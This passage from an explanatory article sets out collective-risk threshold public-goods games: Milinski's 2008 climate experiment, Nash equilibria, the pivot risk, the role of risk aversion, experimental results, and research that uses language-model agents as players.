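# Threshold public-goods games with collective risk: fair shares, free-riding and the behaviour of AI agents

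## The rules of the collective-risk game

In a collective-risk game, each member of a group decides how much of their own money to pay into a common pool. If the pool misses a target, everyone may lose the money they kept. The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced this experiment in 2008 as a laboratory model of the effort to prevent dangerous climate change. Researchers now also run it with language models, the systems behind AI assistants, as players.

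The game models situations like that of six households who live behind a levee that needs raising before the flood season. The work costs a fixed sum. If the households collect it, all six are safe, but if they fall even a little short, the levee stays too low and a flood may destroy everything they have, including the savings of those who paid most. Each household wants the levee raised but would prefer that the other five pay for it.

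A similar problem arises in shared computing. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes many AI assistants, each working for a different user, that all draw on one online service with limited capacity. An assistant that draws heavily serves its own user well, but when too many do so the service slows down for everybody. Unlike the households, which have to pay in, the assistants have to hold back, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* treats restraint and payment as two forms of the same problem.

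### Public goods, free-riding and the fair share

The raised levee is a public good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, economists use that term for a good with two properties: one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and nobody can exclude those who did not pay. Keeping one house dry takes no protection away from the house opposite, and there is no way to withhold the levee's protection from a single household that did not pay.

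That second property makes free-riding possible. To free-ride is to contribute less than one's fair share while relying on others to reach the target, and a full free-rider contributes nothing. The fair share is the target divided equally among the players, which is T/N for a target T and N players, or T/(NR) per round if the players contribute over R rounds. "Fair" here means only "equal", whether or not an equal split is just when some households are richer than others.

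Two ideas from game theory help in judging how such a group fares. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only their own choice. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no change could make one player better off without making another worse off. A group can easily be in an equilibrium that is not efficient, and the simplest public-goods experiment has such an equilibrium.

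### Fixed returns and thresholds

*Public Goods* (Ledyard, 1993) introduces the field with a game in which four students receive $5 each and privately put some of it into an envelope. The experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among the four. Each dollar given returns 50 cents to every student, so the giver loses 50 cents while the other three together gain $1.50. This is a linear public-goods game, meaning that each unit given yields the same return no matter how much the giver or the others contribute.

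Giving nothing is therefore always the best choice for a player who cares only about money. If the other three give everything, the player who gives nothing ends with $12.50 and they get $7.50 each. In the only Nash equilibrium, all four keep their $5, though each would have had $10 if all four had given everything. Ledyard reports that real groups typically contribute 40% to 60% of the group optimum.

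In a threshold game, contributions earn no fixed return. Cadsby and Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, gave ten students 10 tokens each and promised each a reward if the group's contributions reached a set total. If the target is 50, the reward is 20 and the other nine have given 45, the tenth player's 5 tokens bring everyone the reward and leave the tenth player 15 ahead. The same 5 tokens achieve nothing if the others have given only 30. They also achieve nothing if the others have already given 50, because the reward does not grow beyond the target.

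So keeping one's money is no longer best whatever the others do. This means the game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known model of failed cooperation, in which not cooperating always pays better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some free-rider problems lack this feature, and quotes David Hume, who came close to the point in 1739–40. Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but that among a thousand people each looks for a pretext to leave the burden to the rest. A player in a threshold game may be in either position, depending on how close the others have brought the total to the target.

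In some versions of the game, players don't know the threshold. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), language-model agents contribute up to 20 tokens a round to a project that pays nothing until their accumulated contributions cross a hidden threshold of 800. It then pays each agent 40 tokens in every remaining round, so early contributions are a kind of investment that returns nothing unless enough other agents also contribute.

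### What a refund changes

The theory of such games goes back to Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*. Each player decides only whether to make a fixed contribution, and the group gets the good if enough players contribute. Palfrey and Rosenthal compared the game with and without a refund when too few contribute. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, credit them with the example of an office coffee club whose collector returns the money if too little comes in.

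Without a refund, a player has two reasons not to contribute. The others may pay too little, so that the contribution is wasted, or they may pay enough without it. A refund removes only the first reason. Suppose the club needs four payers and only two come forward. If the collector keeps the money, each would have done better to pay nothing, so this is not an equilibrium. If the collector returns it, neither would gain by not paying, and no single colleague could save the club by joining, so this is an equilibrium. The refund thus adds equilibria in which the group fails. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that, when players choose with certainty, every equilibrium without a refund is also an equilibrium with one, and the refund adds others. When players instead randomise between paying and not paying, each equilibrium without a refund has a counterpart with a refund in which the expected number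 of contributors is higher.

Bagnoli and Lipman reached a more hopeful result by letting people give any amount toward a streetlight. They excluded strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse, and they required the remaining equilibria to survive small mistakes by other players. Every remaining outcome was efficient. The result assumes that every player knows what the streetlight is worth to each player, which Bagnoli and Lipman call a very strong assumption.

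The experiments by Cadsby and Maynes suggest that people give much less when they fear their contributions will be wasted. With a target of 50 tokens and a reward of 7.5, two groups without a refund gave almost nothing in the last five rounds. A group with a refund averaged 49.2 tokens over the same rounds and reached the target in two of them. The difference was even larger at a target of 75, although that comparison rests on only seven sessions. It was not significant at a target of 25, where little was at risk.

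Yet a refund does not eliminate free-riding. Two groups with a refund, a target of 75 and a reward of 10 averaged about 74 and 66 tokens in the last five rounds and never reached the target. The players kept trying to reach it while also trying to contribute a little less.

### The game of 2008

Milinski and colleagues used the harsher rule, with no refunds. Six players start with 40 euros each, and the group's target is 120 euros. In each of ten rounds, the players simultaneously pay 0, 2 or 4 euros each into the pool, then see what each of the others paid.

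If the pool reaches 120 euros, the players keep whatever they did not pay in. If it falls short, a lottery decides whether they lose all the money they kept. The loss probability was 90% for some groups, 50% for others and 10% for the rest. Players never get back what they paid in, even if the group misses the target or overshoots it. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which describes a later experiment that repeated the original set-up, adds that the 120 euros were meant for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, so a successful group also paid for a real advertisement. Most of the original groups failed, and even at the 90% risk only about half succeeded.

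A player who pays 4 euros in every round spends the 40 they began with, so a group could raise 240 euros, twice what it needs. The fair share is 120/6 = 20 euros, half of each player's money. This works out to 2 euros per round, the middle of the three options, and a group whose members all choose that option in all ten rounds raises exactly the target amount. The fair share is therefore unusually easy to find, perhaps easier than it would be for any real levee.

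Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, write the payoff of player i as follows:

- If X ≥ T: uᵢ = e − xᵢ
- If X < T: uᵢ = 0 with probability p, and uᵢ = e − xᵢ with probability 1 − p

Here uᵢ is the amount player i takes home, and e is the 40-euro endowment each player starts with. xᵢ is the player's total contribution over all ten rounds, and X is the sum of everyone's contributions. T is the target of 120, and p is the loss probability. When the group misses the target, the player's expected payoff, the average over many runs of the lottery, is (1 − p)(e − xᵢ).

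Under this formula, players gain from reaching the target only because it removes the risk to the money they have kept. That gain is worth p(e − xᵢ) on average. The students in the Cadsby and Maynes experiments all received the same prize, whereas in this game the target is worth most to the player who has kept the most, the biggest free-rider.

### A game that ends at 118

Suppose the loss probability is 0.9, and call the players A to F. A is generous at the start and B slightly so, while C and D pay 2 euros in every round. E pays 2 euros in each of the first nine rounds. F pays nothing for three rounds and 2 euros in each round after that. With one round left, the pool holds 108 euros, so the group will reach 120 exactly if all six pay 2 more. Five of them do, but E pays nothing, perhaps hoping that somebody else will put in 4, and the pool ends at 118.

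| Player | Paid in | Kept | Expected payoff at 118 | Payoff if E had paid 2 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 16 | 1.60 | 16 |
| B | 22 | 18 | 1.80 | 18 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 2.00 | 20 |
| D | 20 | 20 | 2.00 | 20 |
| E | 18 | 22 | 2.20 | 20 |
| F | 14 | 26 | 2.60 | 26 |

The 2.20 euros is an average. Nine times in ten all six players leave with nothing, and one time in ten they leave with the amounts in the "Kept" column. To save 2 euros, E gave up a certain 20 euros for an expected 2.20. Any of the others could also have brought the group to the target by paying 4 euros in the last round instead of 2. Even A, who had paid the most, would then have kept a certain 14 euros instead of an expected 1.60. Since every player could have gained by changing their own choice, the outcome is not a Nash equilibrium.

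Falling just short of the threshold is also worse for the group than contributing nothing. Six players who contribute nothing each enter the lottery with 40 euros and can expect to keep 4 euros apiece, or 24 in all. The group that stopped at 118 euros can expect to keep 12.20 in all. Willis and colleagues use a simpler version of the game, in which each player either contributes or does not, and at least half must contribute. A sure benefit replaces the lottery. In this version too, the group does worst when it is exactly one contributor short.

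F's position shows why free-riding stays tempting even in a group that succeeds. Huynh and colleagues prove that the difference between two players' expected payoffs in the same group equals the difference between their contributions if the group reached the target, and 1 − p times that difference if it missed. F paid 10 euros less than A, so F ends 10 euros ahead of A after a success and, on average, 1 euro ahead after a failure. As long as p is below 1, the player who pays less has the higher expected payoff either way. But F also had the most to lose, since reaching the target was worth 23.40 euros to F and only 14.40 to A. A player who wants to beat the others in the group should pay as little as possible, while a player who wants as much money as possible has to care whether the pool reaches 120. The game has several equilibria, including one in which nobody pays anything.

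### What was new, and why language models now play it

Milinski and colleagues listed four features that set their dilemma apart from earlier ones:

- Players must decide again and again before they learn the outcome.
- They lose what they contribute, with no refunds.
- They do not know how much the public good, here a climate that stays safe, is really worth.
- The private money that players have kept is itself at stake, with a certain probability, if the group misses the target.

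Palfrey and Rosenthal had studied thresholds without refunds before the collective-risk game was introduced. The value of reaching the target is less uncertain in the laboratory than for the real climate, because players know the loss probability and can work out what reaching the target is worth to them. The threat to private money changes the game most. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* also distinguishes the collective-risk game, in which players try to prevent a collective loss, from the linear game, in which they build up a collective benefit.

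Researchers give the game to language models because people increasingly let these systems act for them where many separate decisions shape a shared result. Examples from Huynh and colleagues include budget allocation and shared computing. The rules are short enough to fit in a prompt, and the payoffs are simple enough to calculate what a self-interested player would do at each level of risk. An experimenter can then change the risk, or the behaviour of the other five players, and see whether the model's contributions change.

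## When free-riding is an equilibrium and when paying the fair share is

The equilibria are easiest to find with the ten rounds collapsed into one. Each of the six players picks a single total, any even number of euros from 0 to 40, without seeing the others' choices. As before, a player who pays xᵢ keeps e − xᵢ if the pool X reaches the target T, and expects (1 − p)(e − xᵢ) if it doesn't. Suppose also that the loss probability p is below 1 and that players are risk neutral, caring only about their own average winnings. Huynh and colleagues solve this version by asking whether any player would want to change their payment when the pool ends below, above or exactly on the target.

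### Three cases

If the pool ends below 120, a player who contributed xᵢ > 0 has an expected payoff of (1 − p)(e − xᵢ). Had they paid nothing, the pool would still have missed the target and their expected payoff would have been higher, at (1 − p)e. So a group that misses the target can be in equilibrium only if all six players pay nothing. That outcome is an equilibrium because one player acting alone can raise the pool to at most 40, a third of the target, and would give up money without reducing the risk.

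All payments are even, so a pool that ends above 120 euros holds at least 122. A contributor could have paid 2 euros less and the pool would still have reached 120, so no such outcome is an equilibrium.

That leaves a pool of exactly 120. Paying more would buy nothing. Paying less would make the group miss, and a player who is going to cause a miss anyway does best to pay nothing at all and expect (1 − p)e. Each player is therefore content to stay put as long as

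e − xᵢ ≥ (1 − p)e, which rearranges to xᵢ ≤ pe.

When the group fails, a player who has kept everything loses pe on average. This is 36 euros at a 90% risk and 4 euros at a 10% risk, and nobody will pay more than that to prevent the loss.

In equilibrium, either nobody pays, or the pool equals the target exactly and no one pays more than p times e. *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2013) gives the same condition for any number of players and notes that it holds even when they divide the cost unfairly. The older threshold game with fixed contributions is similar. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that having the efficient number of contributors is an equilibrium in that game, with or without a refund.

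### The pivot risk

The second kind of equilibrium doesn't always exist. If each of N players pays at most pe, the pool can hold at most Npe, and this has to be at least T. The risk must therefore satisfy

p ≥ p* = T/(Ne) = 120/(6 × 40) = 1/2.

Whenever p is at least one half, the fair share of 20 euros is within the limit, so everyone paying 20 is an equilibrium. Below one half, no split of the 120 euros is an equilibrium. Huynh and colleagues call this threshold, p*, the pivot. Meeting the target is like buying insurance that costs the group half of everything it owns, which a risk-neutral buyer would accept only if the chance of losing everything were at least one half. If each player had 80 euros and the target stayed at 120, the pivot would fall to one quarter.

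The calculation also applies to disasters that take only part of the players' money. In the experiment in *Challenging Conventional Wisdom* (Waichman, Requate and colleagues, 2019), a group that missed the target faced a two-thirds chance that everyone would lose three quarters of what they had kept. The expected loss is 2/3 × 3/4, or half of what they kept, so for risk-neutral players this is equivalent to a 50% risk of losing everything.

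| Loss probability | Most a player will pay in equilibrium (pe) | Expected payoff if nobody pays | Payoff if all pay 20 | Equilibria that reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 36 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 28 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 28 | 12 | 20 | 106,743 |
| 0.9 | 36 | 4 | 20 | 1,245,194 |

The last column shows how many ways six players can pay exactly 120 euros in total, each paying an even number of euros within the limit. Splits that differ only in who pays which amount are counted separately. At the pivot, the fair share is the only possible split. At a 90% risk there are more than a million, and the players have to choose the same one without talking to one another. *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026) makes this point about a two-person recycling task, where any pattern of contributions that adds up exactly to the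 threshold counts as an equilibrium. The fair share is the easiest split to guess, but the definition of a Nash equilibrium does not favour it over the others.

### Why "the equilibrium is to free-ride" is incomplete

Descriptions of the game sometimes mention only one of the two kinds of equilibrium. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, write that the one-shot Nash equilibrium "is to free-ride", although the 50% risk in their ten-player version is well above that version's pivot. Nobody paying is an equilibrium at every risk below certainty, but their description leaves out all the equilibria in which the group succeeds.

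It also invites a confusion between an equilibrium and a dominant strategy, a choice that is best whatever the others do. In the linear public-goods game, giving nothing is both. In the collective-risk game, it depends on how much the others have paid. Suppose five players have paid 20 euros each, so that the pool holds 100, and the sixth has yet to decide:

| Sixth player pays | Final pool | Expected payoff at p = 0.9 | Expected payoff at p = 0.1 |
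|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4.00 | 36.00 |
| 10 | 110 | 3.00 | 27.00 |
| 18 | 118 | 2.20 | 19.80 |
| 20 | 120 | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| 22 | 122 | 18.00 | 18.00 |

At a 90% risk, the sixth player keeps five times as much on average by paying the fair share as by paying nothing, but at a 10% risk, paying nothing leaves the player 16 euros better off on average. Paying only part of the fair share, such as 10 or 18 euros, is worse than paying nothing at either risk because it doesn't reduce the risk.

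The same reasoning gives the best reply to any payments by the others. The gap is the amount still missing after they have paid. If the gap is zero or larger than pe, the player should pay nothing; otherwise the player should close it exactly. At a 90% risk, a player should be willing to close a gap of up to 36 euros. Even at a 10% risk, a player who finds the pool at 118 euros should add the last 2 and keep 38 for certain rather than an expected 36. The smallest possible payment in the standard game is 2 euros, so paying nothing is the best choice whatever the others do only if pe is below 2 euros, which means a risk below 5%.

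The difficulty above the pivot is therefore one of trust. Paying nothing is a safe choice in the sense that it yields at least (1 − p)e no matter what anyone else does, whereas the fair share, as Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, observe, needs the cooperation of the rest of the group. How much trust does it take? Let q be the probability that the other five will pay exactly 100 euros between them, and suppose that otherwise they fall so far short that the target is out of reach. Paying 20 then yields 20 with probability q and 20(1 − p) with probability 1 − q, while paying nothing yields 40(1 − p). The fair share is the better choice when

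q ≥ (1 − p)/p.

At a 90% risk, paying the fair share is worthwhile if the probability q that the other five players raise 100 euros is at least one in nine. If each of them independently pays either 20 euros or nothing, all five must pay to reach 100 euros, so each has to be about 64% likely to pay. At a 60% risk, which is still above the 50% pivot, each has to be about 92% likely to pay.

If everyone in the group pays with exactly that probability, nobody can gain by changing, so this is another equilibrium, in which players randomise. Hilbe and colleagues find that its counterpart is unstable in a two-player version where the target equals one player's endowment and each player gives nothing, half or everything. Paying becomes the better choice for everyone if there are slightly more fair-sharers, and the population then moves toward universal payment, whereas it moves toward no payment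 if there are slightly fewer.

### The fair share as a benchmark of efficiency

Kumar and colleagues also call the fair share the Pareto optimum. Whether it is Pareto efficient depends on the risk, and even when it is, many other outcomes are too.

The group's total expected payoff is 6e − X if the pool reaches the target and (1 − p)(6e − X) if it doesn't. The best successful outcome for the group as a whole is therefore a pool of exactly 120, which leaves 120 euros in the players' hands. The best failing outcome is an empty pool, which leaves 240(1 − p) on average. Per player, the most a group can achieve is

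opt(p) = max{(1 − p)e, e − T/N},

which is 40(1 − p) below the pivot and 20 above it.

Above the pivot, the group can never expect to keep more than 120 euros in total. The fair share is Pareto efficient because when all six pay 20 euros, each keeps 20, and nobody could have more without somebody else having less. The same is true of every other way of paying exactly 120 euros. If the players pay 36, 36, 36, 12, 0 and 0, they keep 4, 4, 4, 28, 40 and 40, which also adds up to 120. At a 90% risk this split is also an equilibrium, but only just, because the three who pay 36 euros keep 4, exactly what they would expect to keep if they paid nothing and let the group fail. Payments of 40, 40, 40, 0, 0 and 0 are efficient too, but they are not an equilibrium, since each of the three payers would do better to pay nothing and take a 10% chance of keeping the 40 euros.

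Pareto efficiency therefore does not measure fairness here, and a group that departs from equal shares may waste nothing. Waste is better measured by how far the group's total falls short of opt(p), which does not depend on how a successful group split the contributions. A study of fairness needs the fair share as a benchmark and should state that it uses one.

Below the 50% pivot, paying the fair share is inefficient. At a 10% risk, six players who pay 20 euros each keep 20 each, while six who pay nothing expect to keep 36 each. Nobody paying is also the only equilibrium at this risk, so individual and collective interests coincide and there is no dilemma. A group that cooperates by raising the full 120 euros pays far more than the protection is worth. At exactly 50%, the two outcomes are worth the same to a risk-neutral player, so results at that risk are a poor test of whether players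 chose well.

### What ten rounds add

Over ten rounds, players can react to one another's payments, for example by threatening to stop paying if others do, or by promising to make up a shortfall. Huynh and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the totals that can be paid in equilibrium, at least when players don't randomise.

Half of the proof is easy. If each player follows a fixed schedule of payments whatever happens, and the payments add up to their share in one of the equilibria above, then no player can influence what the others pay. The game therefore reduces to the one-shot version, and no one gains by deviating.

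The other half of the argument must rule out new equilibrium outcomes. A player who pays 0 in every round can expect at least (1 − p)e, however the others respond, so no player can expect less than that in equilibrium. Therefore, if the group misses the target, everyone has paid nothing, and if it reaches the target, no one has paid more than pe. The group also cannot overshoot in equilibrium. Anyone who pays after the pool has reached 120 would do better to stop. If the overshoot happens in the round that reaches the target, one of that round's contributors could have paid 2 euros less. The group would still reach the target, because the others choose their payments at the same time and cannot react before the round ends.

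Huynh and colleagues claim nothing about subgame perfection. This stricter standard requires each strategy to remain the best choice after every possible history, including histories that the strategies would never produce. Fixed schedules fail it because a player scheduled to pay 2 euros a round would keep paying even after the other five had stopped and the group could no longer reach 120 euros.

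The amount a player should be willing to pay changes as the game goes on, because the money already in the pool is gone either way. Tavoni and colleagues ran a version with a 50% risk in which the computer made every player pay 2 euros in each of the first three rounds, leaving each with 34 euros. If nobody paid any more, each could expect to keep 17 euros, but if they all went on paying 2 a round, each would keep 20. A player could then reasonably pay up to 22 euros over the whole game, keeping 18, although the limit at the start would have been 20. At any point, helping to reach the target is worthwhile if the player's remaining payments total no more than the risk, p, times the money the player still holds.

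Under this rule, players facing a low risk can be right to pay in the last round even though they should never have started paying. Suppose six players face a 10% risk and each pays 2 euros a round anyway. After eight rounds, each holds 24 euros and has 4 left to pay, which is more than a tenth of 24, so they should all stop. After nine rounds, each holds 22 euros and has only 2 left to pay, which is less than a tenth of 22. They should now finish, because a certain 20 euros is better than an expected 19.80. Early contributions are therefore better evidence than late ones of whether a player has taken the risk into account.

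Playing several rounds also lets players find out whom they can trust. Hilbe and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who suggested that two parties afraid of being cheated over a large donation could divide it into small instalments, so that each could test the other's good faith while risking little money. Their smallest example has two players and two rounds. One possible strategy is to wait in the first round and pay in the second only if the other player has already paid. This strategy succeeds with a partner who pays first, but if both players use it, neither ever pays.

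Starting late can make sense, though, because it prevents players from exploiting one another. If all six players pay nothing for the first five rounds, the group can still reach 120 euros, but only if everyone pays the maximum of 4 euros in each of the five remaining rounds. No player can then make up for another, so each knows that holding back even once will make the group miss the target. Waiting thus works as a commitment not to pay more than the fair share. Hilbe and colleagues obtain this plan by backward induction, reasoning from the last round to the first, for players who all intend to reach the target. The plan leaves no room for error, and the players in the 2008 experiment went only part of the way toward it by putting off some of their payments.

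The equilibrium result does not hold at p = 1. When missing the target is certain to cost everyone all their money, paying into a failing pool no longer makes a player worse off, because they would have lost the money anyway. For example, if all six players pay 10 euros each, the pool holds 60 euros and everyone ends with nothing. No player can change their own payoff, because paying less still leaves them with nothing and paying more cannot bring the pool to 120. This is therefore a weak equilibrium, and there are many others like it. The welfare optimum does not change, since a group that pays exactly 120 still keeps 120 and a group that fails keeps nothing.

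### Earning more than the others and earning more

Two lines prove the rule that put F, the lowest contributor, ahead of everyone else in the group that stopped at 118 euros. Players i and j in the same group face the same pool and the same lottery, so they differ only in what they have paid:

- If X ≥ T: uᵢ − uⱼ = (e − xᵢ) − (e − xⱼ) = xⱼ − xᵢ
- If X < T: uᵢ − uⱼ = (1 − p)(e − xᵢ) − (1 − p)(e − xⱼ) = (1 − p)(xⱼ − xᵢ)

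Both differences are positive when xᵢ < xⱼ and p is below 1. The lottery cannot reverse the order, because both players have nothing if the disaster strikes, and the one who paid less has more if it doesn't.

This compares two players in one outcome, while an equilibrium compares two outcomes for one player, so it does not prove that free-riding pays. In the earlier example, five players have paid 20 euros each and the risk is 90%. If the sixth player pays nothing, that player expects 4 euros and the others expect 2 each. If the sixth player pays 20, all six keep 20 euros. Free-riding therefore leaves the sixth player ahead of the others but 16 euros worse off in expectation than paying the fair share. Which comparison matters depends on what happens to the winnings afterwards, particularly whether others copy whoever earned most in the group.

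### How much caution would justify paying at low risk

The analysis so far assumes that players care only about expected payoffs. At a 10% risk, such a player has no reason to plan on paying the fair share, whatever they believe about the others, because paying 20 euros leaves at most 20 and paying nothing leaves an expected 36 at least. Generosity doesn't justify paying either. If the other five have paid 20 euros each, the sixth player's 20 euros raise the others' combined expected payoff from 90 to 100, a gain of 10 that costs the sixth player an expected 16.

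A cautious person might still prefer a certain 20 euros to a 90% chance of 40. Waichman and colleagues write the equilibrium condition for any utility function, meaning any rule for how much a given sum is worth to the player. The fair share passes if the utility of the certain 20 is at least as high as the average utility of paying nothing and facing the lottery. Huynh and colleagues work out how cautious the player would have to be. They use a standard measure, the coefficient of relative risk aversion γ, with the utility of w euros given by w^(1−γ)/(1−γ) for γ below 1. At γ = 0 the player is risk neutral, and higher values mean more caution. The player prefers the certain 20 if

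20^(1−γ) ≥ (1 − p) × 40^(1−γ).

Dividing both sides by 20^(1−γ) and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

γ ≥ 1 − log₂(1/(1 − p)).

The right-hand side falls from 0.85 at p = 0.1 to 0.49 at p = 0.3, and reaches zero at the pivot, as it should. When γ is 1 or more, the formula for utility changes and ending with nothing becomes infinitely bad, so even the smallest risk justifies the payment.

A minority of people, though not a tiny one, would be cautious enough to pay the fair share at a 10% risk, which takes a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.85. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) had people choose ten times between a safer and a riskier lottery and inferred each person's coefficient from the number of safe choices. With real prizes of $40 or $32 in the safer lottery and $77 or $2 in the riskier one, which are close to the sums in the collective-risk game, 17% of subjects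 had coefficients above 0.97. Another 22% fell between 0.68 and 0.97, a range that Holt and Laury label "very risk averse". With prizes one twentieth as large, the two shares were only 4% and 13%.

Estimates from outside the laboratory look higher. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) combined 1,021 estimates from 92 studies and, after correcting for publication bias, found a mean of 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance. But those studies infer risk aversion from how people spread their consumption over time. A coefficient of 1 applied to a person's whole budget implies almost no caution about 40 euros, because that is such a small part of the budget. It would explain paying the fair share at 10% only for somebody who treats the money in the game as all they have.

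The figure of 0.85 also holds only if the player is certain that the other five will pay. If the player sees only a 50% chance of that, and expects the group to fail otherwise, the required coefficient rises to 0.92. Strong risk aversion could still explain why someone pays 20 euros at a 10% risk, so the payment alone does not show that the player ignored the odds.

### Payments that no attitude to risk can justify

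This ambiguity does not arise in two situations. In both, any payment, however small, is dominated because it lowers the player's own payoff whatever the others do.

When the risk is zero (p = 0), players keep e − xᵢ whether or not the pool reaches 120, so each euro paid is a euro less. Caution gives no reason to pay, since the choice is between a certain 40 euros and a certain 20. Concern for the others gives no reason either, because their money is already safe. The one exception would be a player who values what the money is used for, as some students in the original experiment may have valued the climate advertisement it was meant to fund.

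The other is a settled outcome, when no further payment can change whether the group reaches the target. Success is settled once the pool holds 120 euros, which takes at least five rounds, with all six players paying 4 euros in each. Failure is settled once the pool would fall short of 120 even if the group paid the maximum of 24 euros in every remaining round. A group that has paid nothing can still succeed after round 5, but after round 6 it could raise only 96. Once failure is settled, paying only reduces the sum that the player takes into the lottery, which lowers the player's expected payoff unless the lottery is certain to be lost.

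Once the outcome is settled, beliefs about the other players matter as little as caution does, because the history of payments already shows everything the player needs to know. A player might still go on paying by mistake, because Huynh and colleagues did not show the running total and players had to add up the history to know that the pool had reached 120. That mistake cannot explain payments at zero risk, where the total does not affect what a player keeps.

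## How often people reach the target at high, medium and low risk

In theory, self-interested players facing a 90% risk of loss will either raise exactly 120 euros or pay nothing, and players facing a 10% risk will pay nothing. Milinski and colleagues tested this in 2008 with 30 groups of six students, ten groups at each of three risk levels. Most groups paid a lot of money but still missed the target.

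| Loss probability | Groups that reached 120 euros | Average pool | Average paid per player | Expected payoff per player | Expected payoff if nobody had paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | 118.2 | 19.7 | 10.8 | 4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | 92.2 | 15.4 | 13.3 | 20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | 73.0 | 12.2 | 25.1 | 36 |

The 90% risk was the only one at which the students' expected payoff, calculated from the average pools, was higher than if everybody had kept their money. At 10%, each student gave up about 11 euros of expected winnings and got no protection in return.

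The students responded to the risk, but much less than the theory predicts. The average pool was only 38% smaller at 10% risk than at 90%, although the risk was one ninth as large. Fair-sharing was far from universal at 10% risk, since an average pool of 73 euros means that, on average, at most three or four players per group could have paid 20 euros or more.

Ten groups per risk level is a small sample. If five of ten groups succeed, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 81%, and if none succeed, with a rate as high as 31% (exact 95% confidence intervals). Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The difference between groups at 90% and 10% risk is statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.03), but the difference between groups at 90% and 50% risk is not (p = 0.14). An experimenter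 would need about twenty groups at each risk level for a good chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 50% and 10%.

### From the first round to the last

Nearly everyone paid the fair share of 2 euros in the first round. Some players then stopped paying, and their groups fell behind. At the 90% risk, other players paid more late in the game to make up the difference. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that contributions in the 2008 experiment stayed below the fair-share pace until near the end, and that the successful groups caught up in the last rounds.

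The five groups that failed at 90% risk came close to the target. They averaged 112.8 euros, 7.2 euros short, which is about four 2-euro payments out of the sixty decisions a group makes. Their members had paid 18.8 euros each on average and had a 90% chance of losing the remaining 21.2, so each could expect to keep 2.12 euros. That is less than the roughly 19.4 euros that members of successful groups kept, and less than the 4 euros that players could expect in a group that paid nothing.

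### Why groups failed at 90%

Free-riding is the obvious explanation for failure, since a group misses the target if several players leave it to others to close the gap. Poor coordination could also cause failure, even when all players mean to do their part, because a group that has fallen behind has no agreed rule for who should pay the extra.

A third possibility is that some players refuse to reward unfair ones. Suppose a player has paid 20 euros and could save the group by paying 2 more. Doing so would leave the player with a certain 18 euros instead of an expected 2, but it would also let a free-rider keep 30. People turn down money for similar reasons in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. Responders often reject splits they consider unfair.

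The payments alone cannot fully separate these explanations. They show who paid less than the fair share, but a player who has already paid 20 euros and pays nothing in the last round may be counting on someone else, misjudging the others or punishing them. The groups that succeeded show some evidence of imperfect coordination. Their pools averaged 123.6 euros, and neither free-riding nor spite would lead anyone to pay more than the target requires, although caution might. The number of ways to split the cost does not seem to be the main obstacle, because more groups succeeded at 90% risk than at 50%, even though far more splits are equilibria at 90%.

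### Why people paid at 10%

People may pay at a 10% risk because they are strongly risk-averse. They may also pay because they care about the real climate, since a successful group's money paid for a newspaper advertisement.

Neither motive easily explains an average pool of 73 euros, because the protection and the advertisement each required the full 120. Either motive might lead a player to pay in the early rounds in the hope that others would join in, but neither gives a reason to keep paying once the target is out of reach. The average pool does not show whether people did keep paying. After seven rounds at a steady 7.3 euros a round, a group could still have reached 120 if everyone had switched to the maximum, but after eight rounds it could not. Some students may simply have started with the middle option because it looked fair.

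An experimenter could test the climate motive by running the same game with and without the advertisement. Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026) reviewed 165 studies in *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* and found none that directly compared a game with and without a real climate outcome. They also found none that compared a climate description of a game with a neutral one.

### A month of daily games

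The main thing missing from the 2008 data is a record of what players expected of one another. Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021) recorded these expectations daily in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*. They recruited 286 people in Spain to play online once a day for 28 days in groups of six. Each day every player received 100 points and decided once how many to contribute. The target was 300 points, so the fair share was 50. If a group missed the target, there was a 90% or 60% chance that its members would lose what they had kept that day. The researchers reshuffled the groups daily and destroyed the contributions, so no climate project benefited.

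One set of participants played at 90% risk through day 14 and at 60% afterwards, and the other set played in the opposite order. Both risks are above this game's pivot of 50%, so the experiment compares high risk with moderate risk and does not test whether people stop paying when protection costs more than it is worth.

Groups reached the target 75% of the time when the risk was 90% and 48% of the time when it was 60%. Average contributions differed much less, at 52.2 and 48.0 points per player. Because a group needs an average of 50 points per player to reach the target, this difference of about four points decided the outcome for many groups. A quarter of the groups at 90% risk still failed even though the average contribution was above 50, because individual contributions varied and some groups happened to include several low contributors.

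#### What people expected and approved of

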